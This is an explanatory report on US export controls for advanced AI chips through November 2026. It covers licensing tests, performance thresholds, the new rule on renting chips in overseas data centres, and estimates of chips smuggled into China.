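# US export controls on AI chips and overseas data centres in November 2026, and China's drive for chip self-reliance

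## What US chip controls cover and how they work

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Five days after the department released the rule, The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, had spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain such chips. The newspaper also suggested that the rule could make Beijing see a more urgent need for self-reliance, its policy goal of designing and making the chips China needs without foreign suppliers.

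Export controls are rules on which goods, software and technology may leave a country and who may receive them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs US controls on items with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The AI chips at issue are processors that do the large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models, and the best known come from the American company Nvidia.

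### Why the United States controls AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls advanced AI chips because of what buyers could build with them, although many buyers want them for ordinary business. In an October 2023 rule that still supplies much of the framework, BIS (2023) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It added that China wants the chips and the models to help its armed forces overtake those of the United States and its allies. The November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), also lists cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. On this reasoning, the danger comes from the trained model, regardless of where the chips are located, so renting became a problem for controls that BIS had built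 around shipments.

Under Executive Order 14434, US documents now use "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "AI", so the "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are AI chips.

People have worried almost since the controls began that they might help Chinese chipmakers. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for comments on its first AI chip rule, issued in October 2022, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the rule was too broad and that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about acting alone in ways that put US companies at a disadvantage, and that it meant to keep the controls as focused as possible. It did not estimate the size of the risk.

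### Licences, exports and transfers

A licence is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for an export or another regulated activity. In its definitions, BIS distinguishes a licence from a licence exception, which is a standing authorisation that lets an exporter go ahead without applying if the transaction meets the stated conditions.

A licence requirement can come close to a ban, depending largely on the policy officials follow when they review applications. The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for AI chips going to China and a presumption of approval for most other countries where it required a licence. Officials can also loosen the policy while keeping the requirement, as they did in 2026 when the United States licensed sales of one powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, to some Chinese customers. For the overseas data centres covered by the November rule, officials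 are to decide case by case.

Exports, reexports and in-country transfers can all need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States, a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

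If an American company ships a server full of AI chips from California to Norway, that is an export. If the Norwegian buyer later sends the server to Kenya, that is a reexport. If the buyer instead sells it to another firm in Norway, or keeps it in place but puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer. A stop along the way does not change the destination, so a crate that passes through Singapore on its way from California to Shanghai counts as an export to China.

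An item of US origin remains subject to the EAR however many times it changes hands, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* (2015). A foreign company that breaks the rules risks civil penalties and the loss of its right to receive US exports. Losing that right could well harm a business that depends on American hardware more than a fine would.

### Destination, recipient and use

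A licence may be needed to move an item because of where it is going, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it. Any one of these reasons can be enough.

BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The most important for chip controls is Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. China includes Hong Kong for this purpose, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not on the list, but the chip rules treat it the same way. The 2023 rule also required licences for AI chips going to countries in two other groups, D:1 and D:4, unless the country was also on one of BIS's lists of favoured partners.

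Since 17 November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has based licence requirements on where the recipient and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, are headquartered, as well as on where the chips are going. If either is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, the seller needs a licence wherever the recipient is located. Otherwise, a Chinese company could avoid the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in a country where no licence is needed and having the chips delivered there. BIS later moved the requirement into a rule that it then declined to enforce, so exporters asked whether it still applied to the most powerful chips. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it did.

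The headquarters test applies to the company that receives the chips, not to a customer that only uses them. If a Norwegian firm with Norwegian owners buys the chips and lets a Chinese customer use them, the recipient is the Norwegian firm, and its ultimate parent is in Norway.

An end-use control requires a licence based on what someone will do with an item, wherever the item goes. BIS has long had such controls for weapons proliferation, and more recently for supercomputers in China. The November 2026 rule adds one for data centres that provide computing power above a set threshold to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

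The table applies the tests to four imaginary sales of AI chips by an American company. Norway is an example of a country with no licence requirement based on destination.

| Sale | Licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To a company in Shanghai | Yes | Destination, and the buyer's headquarters |
| To the Norwegian subsidiary of a Shanghai company | Yes | Headquarters of the ultimate parent |
| To a Norwegian-owned data centre in Norway with only European customers | No | No test applies |
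| To the same data centre, when the seller knows it will rent computing power above the threshold to a Shanghai company | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Use |

### Chips from foreign factories

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most of them. A chip can travel from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States, so it is not immediately obvious why a US agency would have authority over the sale.

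The United States controls certain foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule, which places them under the EAR because they were made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the version for AI chips in Part 734, which has two conditions. The product must be of a controlled kind, such as an AI chip above the performance limits or a computer that contains such chips. It must also be the direct product of specified US technology or software, or come from a plant that is itself such a product. A single piece of equipment, including testing equipment, can be enough to meet the second condition if production depends on it.

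Advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American design software and production tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly all the AI chips that a data centre would want. In 2023 it applied to chips going to listed country groups, but it now applies to chips going anywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a global licensing system that BIS never enforced, introduced this worldwide scope. BIS formally withdrew that system in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster count as a major development in its own right.

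Foreign-made goods also generally fall under the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of their value, or more than 10 per cent for a few destinations under the strictest controls.

Neither route covers chips from a factory that uses none of the specified US technology, software or equipment, and no controlled US parts. Such a factory could sell its chips without regard to BIS rules. Full Chinese self-reliance would require factories like that, which are much harder to build than a chip is to design in China.

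BIS has jurisdiction over any item that falls under the EAR, but whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination, recipient and use.

### What a seller has to know

An item's future use is harder to establish than its destination, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ties its end-use controls to what the seller knows. Under its rules, knowledge of a circumstance includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids finding out.

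A seller might receive an order for 2,000 top-end chips, to be delivered to a freight warehouse, from a distributor that opened six weeks ago and has no website or data centre. If the seller asks no questions, it cannot plead ignorance later. It is in a much better position if it asked, checked the answers and fell for good forgeries. The standard is therefore more effective against careless and complicit sellers than against buyers who lie well.

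### Measuring a chip's power

BIS distinguishes AI chips from the processors in laptops and cars mainly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number.

Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

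TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The score multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the numbers because chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a simple count of operations would depend on the number format used. With 16-bit numbers, the H100 performs only about 989 trillion operations a second, but 989 × 16 is 15,824, nearly the same score as it gets with shorter numbers.

Nvidia's data sheet for the fastest version of the H100 lists twice as many 8-bit operations per second, 3,958 trillion, because it assumes the chip uses a shortcut called sparsity to skip calculations involving certain zeros. The TPP calculation excludes sparsity, so it uses 1,979 trillion.

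The main control threshold for a single chip, which BIS set in 2023, is a TPP of 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also come under the strictest controls if its performance per unit of silicon area is high enough. Without this rule, a designer could avoid the controls by splitting one large chip into several small ones. TPP measures only peak arithmetic performance, not how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, though both affect how useful the chip is for AI.

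The TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual scores. Licence applicants were required to calculate the total this way under the EAR text carried in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations. A server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656, and the November rule's threshold of 12 million equals about 758 H100s.

### Renting and shipping

If a company in Shenzhen buys 1,000 H100 chips to train an AI model, the seller needs a licence because the chips are going to China.

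The company can also rent chips abroad, which is called remote access. Its engineers send their code and data over the internet to a data centre in Norway, where the chips train the model, and then download the finished model as a file. The chips never enter China. The only export was their delivery to a Norwegian company, perhaps a year earlier, when that company may have had no Chinese customers.

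A customer that rents chips cannot resell them or take them apart to study them, and the operator can cut off its access at any moment. Those limits might ease concerns about losing the hardware itself, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bases its case for the controls on models, and a model trained on rented chips in Norway is as good as one trained in Shenzhen. In its press release for the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS accordingly described its aim as bringing the treatment of remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipment.

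The new rule still attaches the licence requirement to the chips, rather than redefining renting as an export. The requirement applies when the seller knows at the time of the sale that the data centre will serve such customers above the threshold. It also covers chips already in place, because a change in their end use counts as an in-country transfer. If an operator in Norway starts renting 1,000 H100s to the company in Shenzhen, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for that change. The law before November is less clear. BIS makes claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster call those claims "significant but contestable".

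## October 2022 to October 2026: strict rules on shipments, few on renting

Between October 2022 and October 2026, the United States repeatedly rewrote its AI chip controls, often because chips were still reaching Chinese companies by a route the previous version had missed. Nearly all of these changes concerned shipments. Officials knew by October 2023 that Chinese companies were also using data centres abroad, but for three years they mostly didn't restrict this.

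### October 2022: the first chip thresholds

Until then BIS had worked mainly company by company, through the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence. The Chinese names on it included four organisations involved with supercomputers that US officials believed China used for nuclear weapons work. But the list covered only the organisations named on it. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), released on 7 October, BIS also complained that China's merging of civilian and military industry made it hard to tell what an item would be used for, which weakened controls based on its use.

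The new rule therefore covered a class of chips and a whole country. A chip needed a licence to be shipped to China if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so fast links are a fair sign that a chip suits that work. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial.

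The other half of the rule required licences to supply Chinese plants that made processors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips past comparable limits, according to BIS's press release of the same day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while those for multinationals' plants in China were reviewed case by case. Americans who helped such plants needed licences too. BIS wrote that an ability to make such chips inside China "would be contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The rule was therefore meant to hold back Chinese self-reliance in chips, though its limits on shipments gave China a new reason to pursue it.

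The equipment controls took effect at once and the chip controls two weeks later. Companies complained about the haste. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied a year later that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

Chips needed a licence only if they met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by slowing the links. The A100, its main training chip at the time, met both, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same score but links of 400 gigabytes a second, and so needed no licence. Nvidia later modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800. Slower links make training less efficient, but a customer with enough chips can still train a large model.

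The chip thresholds also applied only to chips going to China. They did not stop a Chinese company from taking delivery at a subsidiary in Singapore or using somebody else's data centre there.

### October 2023: density and headquarters

In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that some chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. It also cited credible public reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and "accessing and operating" data centres outside China.

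To deal with the modified chips, BIS dropped the condition about links and kept the threshold score of 4,800. It also added a test of performance density, meaning TPP per square millimetre of silicon, and set the threshold at 5.92 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on 814 square millimetres of silicon, a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia had split that design into four equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit, but would still have needed a licence because its density would have been the same. A designer could get under the density limit only by reducing the chip's performance relative to its area.

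A less restricted category below this covered chips that BIS thought a well-funded buyer could still use to train large systems. These chips had either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could send them to China under a licence exception if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

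Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, whose TPP of about 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just outside even the lighter category. Its links were as fast as the H100's, since link speed no longer counted, and its fast memory made it good at running already trained models. The table applies the two sets of thresholds to five Nvidia chips.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Over the 2022 threshold? | Over a 2023 threshold? |
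|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the headquarters test to cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up cloud servers in other countries and continuing to train AI models there, and gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but operating elsewhere. It did not define "headquartered", and it asked the public whether sellers could get the information needed to apply the test.

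To make diversion harder, BIS also extended the destination-based requirement beyond China to about forty other countries, but not to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand.

A Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia could still buy as many H100s as it liked and rent them all to a company in Shenzhen. BIS saw at least part of this gap, because in the same rule it requested comments on customers who might rent computing power to develop large AI models with dangerous capabilities. It asked cloud companies what new rules they could accept and how they would recognise such a customer. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report certain large training runs. Officials would then have known who was renting, but renting would not have required a licence.

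The agency had predicted that the 2022 controls would lead to 1,700 licence applications a year, but it received fewer in the first year. Modified chips probably explain some of the difference. A seller has little reason to apply for a licence that officials expect to refuse if it can sell a slightly weaker chip without one.

### December 2024 and January 2025: memory, foundries and the whole world

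In its last two months the Biden administration issued three large rules. The first, on 2 December 2024, targeted what China would need to make AI chips at home. It added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. Some of the equipment controls covered machines made abroad with American technology, although BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other countries that it expected to apply their own controls.

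The December rule also covered high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chip designers had until then been able to buy. This memory consists of stacks of chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Nearly every leading AI chip uses it, because a processor that can do a thousand trillion operations a second is idle much of the time if data arrives too slowly. BIS set the limit at two gigabytes a second per square millimetre of memory, low enough to cover every type then in production. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, made almost all of it.

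Chinese designers could also try to have their processors made in Taiwan. Since 2020 US rules had barred Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, from using the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found TSMC silicon in it. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, another Chinese designer, which had ordered a matching chip.

BIS answered in January 2025 with the foundry due-diligence rule. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and they ordinarily relied on what customers told them about a design. The rule required them to presume that any processor made at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation, or a more advanced one, was a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if the designer was on an approved list or had another recognised status. Otherwise a trusted company had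 to package the processor (mount it in its finished casing) and attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. An H100 has 80 billion. BIS set a higher limit for later years on chips without high-bandwidth memory. Morrison Foerster report that the November 2026 rule narrows these exceptions.

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The third and most ambitious rule was the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS released one week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different countries, which commentators described as three tiers.

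The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Norway, Japan, Britain and Taiwan, and companies based there could receive chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier consisted of the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, which still faced a presumption of denial. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Malaysia, Singapore, India, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and Poland.

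A buyer in the middle tier could get chips in three main ways:

- Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which is about 1,700 H100s.
- Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a cap for the whole country, which BIS set at 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- Operators that met security standards could apply for a standing authorisation with limits of its own. A large American cloud company could get one authorisation for many countries, as long as it kept no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any single middle-tier country.

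The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have affected renting indirectly. Under the 2023 rule, a company could sell 20,000 H100s to a Malaysian data centre without US government approval. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required approval, and officials could have asked who the data centre's customers would be. The rule was broader than that purpose required, since it would also have capped chip purchases by Swiss and Polish data centres with no Chinese customers.

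Nvidia attacked the rule publicly, and governments placed in the middle tier disliked their status. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that these countries would turn to China for AI infrastructure if they could not count on American supplies. The rule raised the old worry about Chinese chipmakers on a much larger scale, because it would have rationed chips in many markets, giving Chinese suppliers an opening to compete there. Those suppliers could barely meet demand at home in early 2025, so the danger lay in later years.

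### May 2025: a rule on the books that nobody enforced

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. The formal withdrawal came a year and a half later, in November 2026. Until then, the worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but officials did not enforce most of it.

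On the same day, BIS published a warning that a seller might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if the seller knew the provider would use them to train a model for a Chinese customer's military-intelligence work or weapons of mass destruction. The warning applied to renting only in these extreme cases, so a Chinese internet company training a chatbot in Malaysia had no obvious reason to worry about it.

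The administration meanwhile reversed its position on the H20. In April it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell the chip to China, although the H20 was below every published threshold. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales. Previously, the government had only decided whether a chip was safe enough to sell to China, without taking a share of the revenue.

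### The affiliates rule and its suspension

In September 2025 BIS tried to close a gap in the Entity List. A listing applied only to the company named, so a listed firm could buy through a legally separate subsidiary. *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year*, a page by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, calls this a loophole and notes that the Treasury's financial sanctions already covered companies at least half-owned by sanctioned parties.

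The affiliates rule took the same approach. It extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, counting those parties' stakes together, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If one listed firm held 30 per cent of a joint venture in Singapore and another held 25 per cent, the restrictions applied to the joint venture.

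For AI chips, the headquarters test already covered a subsidiary whose ultimate parent was in China. The affiliates rule went further because it applied to all the goods that the listing restricted, including ordinary ones, and could cover a part-owned venture whose ultimate parent was outside China. Sellers also had to find out a great deal about who owned their customers.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it for one year on 10 November 2025, after President Trump met President Xi in Busan, South Korea. National Law Review's *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the suspension as one side of an exchange, in which China suspended the sweeping export controls on rare earths that it had announced that October.

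The one-year suspension of the affiliates rule was due to end on 9 November 2026. On 5 November, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the date to 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason and said it would consider public comments on the rule in a later rulemaking. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce, and a similar move by China supports that reading. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that on 9 November China's commerce ministry extended its own suspension of controls on 16 American organisations, also for two months, and attributed the decision to the latest round of trade talks.

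The affiliates rule is suspended but has not been withdrawn. Both governments have used it and similar measures as bargaining tools. The United States released the rule on overseas data centres one week after extending the suspension, so the truce evidently did not completely stop it from tightening chip controls.

### January 2026: the H200 goes on sale to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, but more and faster memory. It is far more powerful than both the H20 and the A800. BIS had stopped Nvidia from selling the A800 to China two years earlier.

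BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies for this review, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not, as its B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

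An applicant had to accept a long list of conditions, several of which protected American buyers. The seller had to certify that exports to China would not delay any order from a US customer or take up factory capacity needed for similar or better chips for the United States. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed 50 per cent of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, so a chip designed only for China, like the H20, would have had an allowance of zero.

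An independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment before it left, to confirm that the chips performed as the application described. The laboratory was allowed to test a sample from each batch and could not have a financial interest in the deal. BIS did not want to rely on the manufacturer's own figures, probably because Nvidia had adjusted earlier chips to fit the limits.

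The remaining conditions dealt with remote access. The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips over a network. The applicant had to list any remote users that were located, or had an ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. BIS therefore required information about who would log in to H200s in Shanghai, while requiring no such information for more powerful chips in a Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia.

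BIS applied the more lenient review only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Oddly, this gave a company in Shenzhen a better chance of getting H200s delivered to Shenzhen than to its own subsidiary in Malaysia. The distinction is defensible, because the conditions on testing and volume were written for direct sales to China, but it gave Chinese companies that wanted computing power abroad another reason to rent it from somebody else.

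#### The 25 per cent charge

President Trump had said that the government would take 25 per cent of the H200 sales. Collecting it posed a legal problem, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control statute forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200, but exempted chips meant for uses such as American data centres.

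The import tariff applies to chips sold to China only because of the route they take. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but to qualify for case-by-case review, Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States for testing and export them from there. The chips incurred the tariff when they entered the United States. Nvidia could have avoided it by shipping them directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, but it would then have faced a presumption of denial.

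The charge makes the policy's purpose less clear, because if a chip is dangerous in Chinese hands, collecting a quarter of its price does not make the United States safer. The administration argued that American technology should keep its lead, and BIS wrote that the change was necessary for the national security benefits of US leadership in AI. Supporters of the sales added that Chinese companies that can buy Nvidia chips have less reason to buy Huawei's. The volume cap and the ban on delaying American orders suggest that officials also saw computing power as scarce and wanted the United States to have more of it.

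BIS expected the new policy to add only about 100 licence applications a year, though a single application could cover a great many chips.

### May 2026: what still applied to Chinese subsidiaries abroad

The AI Diffusion Rule created a further problem by moving the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from BIS's end-use controls to the new worldwide licence requirement, which BIS then declined to enforce.

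In spring 2026, a lawyer could have argued, optimistically, that a seller needed no licence to ship H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company. Malaysia as a destination had required no licence before 2025. Only the headquarters test required one, and its text was now part of a requirement that BIS had said it would not enforce. The test for weaker chips had not moved, so on this reading the law would have been stricter about them than about the H100.

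The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected this reading in its guidance of 31 May 2026. The headquarters requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so it had applied all along. The promise not to enforce did not cover chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, another D:5 country or Macau. A sale to a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia therefore needed a licence unless a licence exception applied, while a sale to a Norwegian-owned buyer there did not.

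BIS was more lenient about chips already in place. It said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips because of the guidance. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore keep its machines running and have them repaired, though the guidance did not excuse any violation in the original purchase. It also referred companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations, so BIS may well have suspected that some sellers had shipped without a licence during the confusion.

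The guidance made clear that licence requirements applied to Chinese companies that owned data centres abroad. It did not cover customers who only rented, which left renting from a non-Chinese owner as the obvious alternative.

### August 2026: Washington considers the rental gap

By then the gap was widely known. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that Chinese companies could rent from data centres both abroad and inside the United States. It supported a bill in Congress that would redefine exports to include remote access. It also argued for addressing both kinds of renting at once, because restricting only foreign data centres would give Chinese companies a reason to rent directly from American ones.

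At the end of August, The Information reported that the Commerce Department was working on controls. According to Gear Live's summary of that report, *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026), the department was concerned about Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in countries without matching restrictions, such as Thailand and Singapore. Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, pointed out that such limits could mean more compliance work for cloud providers and data-centre operators in Southeast Asia. Operators there had about eleven weeks between these reports and the rule.

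## How Chinese companies reached Nvidia chips through other countries

Chinese companies that could not legally import Nvidia's best chips could still get the same computing power by buying chips smuggled into China, which broke US export rules, or by renting chips in data centres abroad, which was largely legal until November 2026. US officials can do little about a chip once it is inside China, but they can press the owner of a rented chip to cut off the customer.

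Researchers measure both in H100 equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, so a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as roughly 2.5. This lets them add up different chips. But like TPP, the unit ignores memory, so it understates the H20, which counts as only 0.15.

### How smuggling works

In a typical scheme, a company outside China orders servers, tells the manufacturer it will use them itself, and passes them to brokers who sell them in China. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, so this last step is fairly open, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the American research group Epoch AI. Reporters have interviewed dozens of sellers there.

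Inspections don't always expose smuggling. In written testimony to Congress in 2025, the policy researcher Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information into smugglers who had learned that inspectors were coming. They copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other equipment.

Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when BIS tightened its thresholds to cover the A800 and H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. The timing suggests that smuggling grew because Chinese buyers had lost their legal supply of good training chips.

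The Information reported in late 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, was training models on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips. Smugglers had shipped them to China from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder's account of the report. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Chinese government records examined by C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks. Little-known suppliers sold them the chips as part of larger contracts.

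C4ADS also used trade records to trace 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These sums are far smaller than the estimates in billions of dollars because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents.

### What prosecutors allege

The largest US case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two other people over an alleged plot to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors say that company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and that a substantial portion went to China, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). No court had convicted the defendants by then.

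The amount that reached China is less certain than the headline figure. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, all from April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that the Southeast Asian company had no room to store or use the servers it was ordering, and that most of them went on to China through brokers. A plea deal in a much smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

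In February 2025, Singapore prosecutors charged Li Ming, a Chinese national, and others with fraud. They allege that Li bought servers with Nvidia chips by telling the American supplier they were for his Singapore company. The servers instead went to Malaysia and then to a third destination that remains unidentified, according to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). Epoch AI counts about 5,600 H100s in his case, worth $140 million. Because the charge is fraud, the case depends on what Li told the supplier, and prosecutors may never have to show where the chips ended up. Li is on bail, and his lawyers declined to comment.

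### How many chips smugglers brought in

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from known cases and assumptions about what they have missed. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published one of the first detailed estimates. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Server listings with stated stock averaged about 1,200 processors each, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s on sale. CNAS described these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Its model, which also used press reports, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled during 2024, with a 90 per cent range from roughly 20,000 to 800,000.

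*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added a simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024. Its estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined was about 452,000 H100e, within a range of 193,500 to 1.345 million. The Super Micro indictment alone raised the 2025 estimate by almost a third when it became public, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

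Epoch AI's estimate, also from April 2026, is higher, at 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the computing power inside China. It averages two calculations:

- The first starts from public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI reduced this figure for false reports and for chips that never reached China, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The median result was 530,000.
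- The second starts from the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of sellers, which Epoch AI put at between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, usually between about 200 and 12,000 a year. The median result was 700,000.

The largest unknown in the first calculation is the share of smuggling that gets detected. The true total is 1.25 times the known cases if investigators and journalists have found 80 per cent of the smuggling, and ten times if they have found 10 per cent. Epoch AI used a median of about 25 per cent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Because of this uncertainty, the combined estimate has a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

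Two unproven cases also make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. Super Micro accounts for about 141,000 H100e and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, for about 111,000. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, but court findings in these two cases could still change the estimate a great deal.

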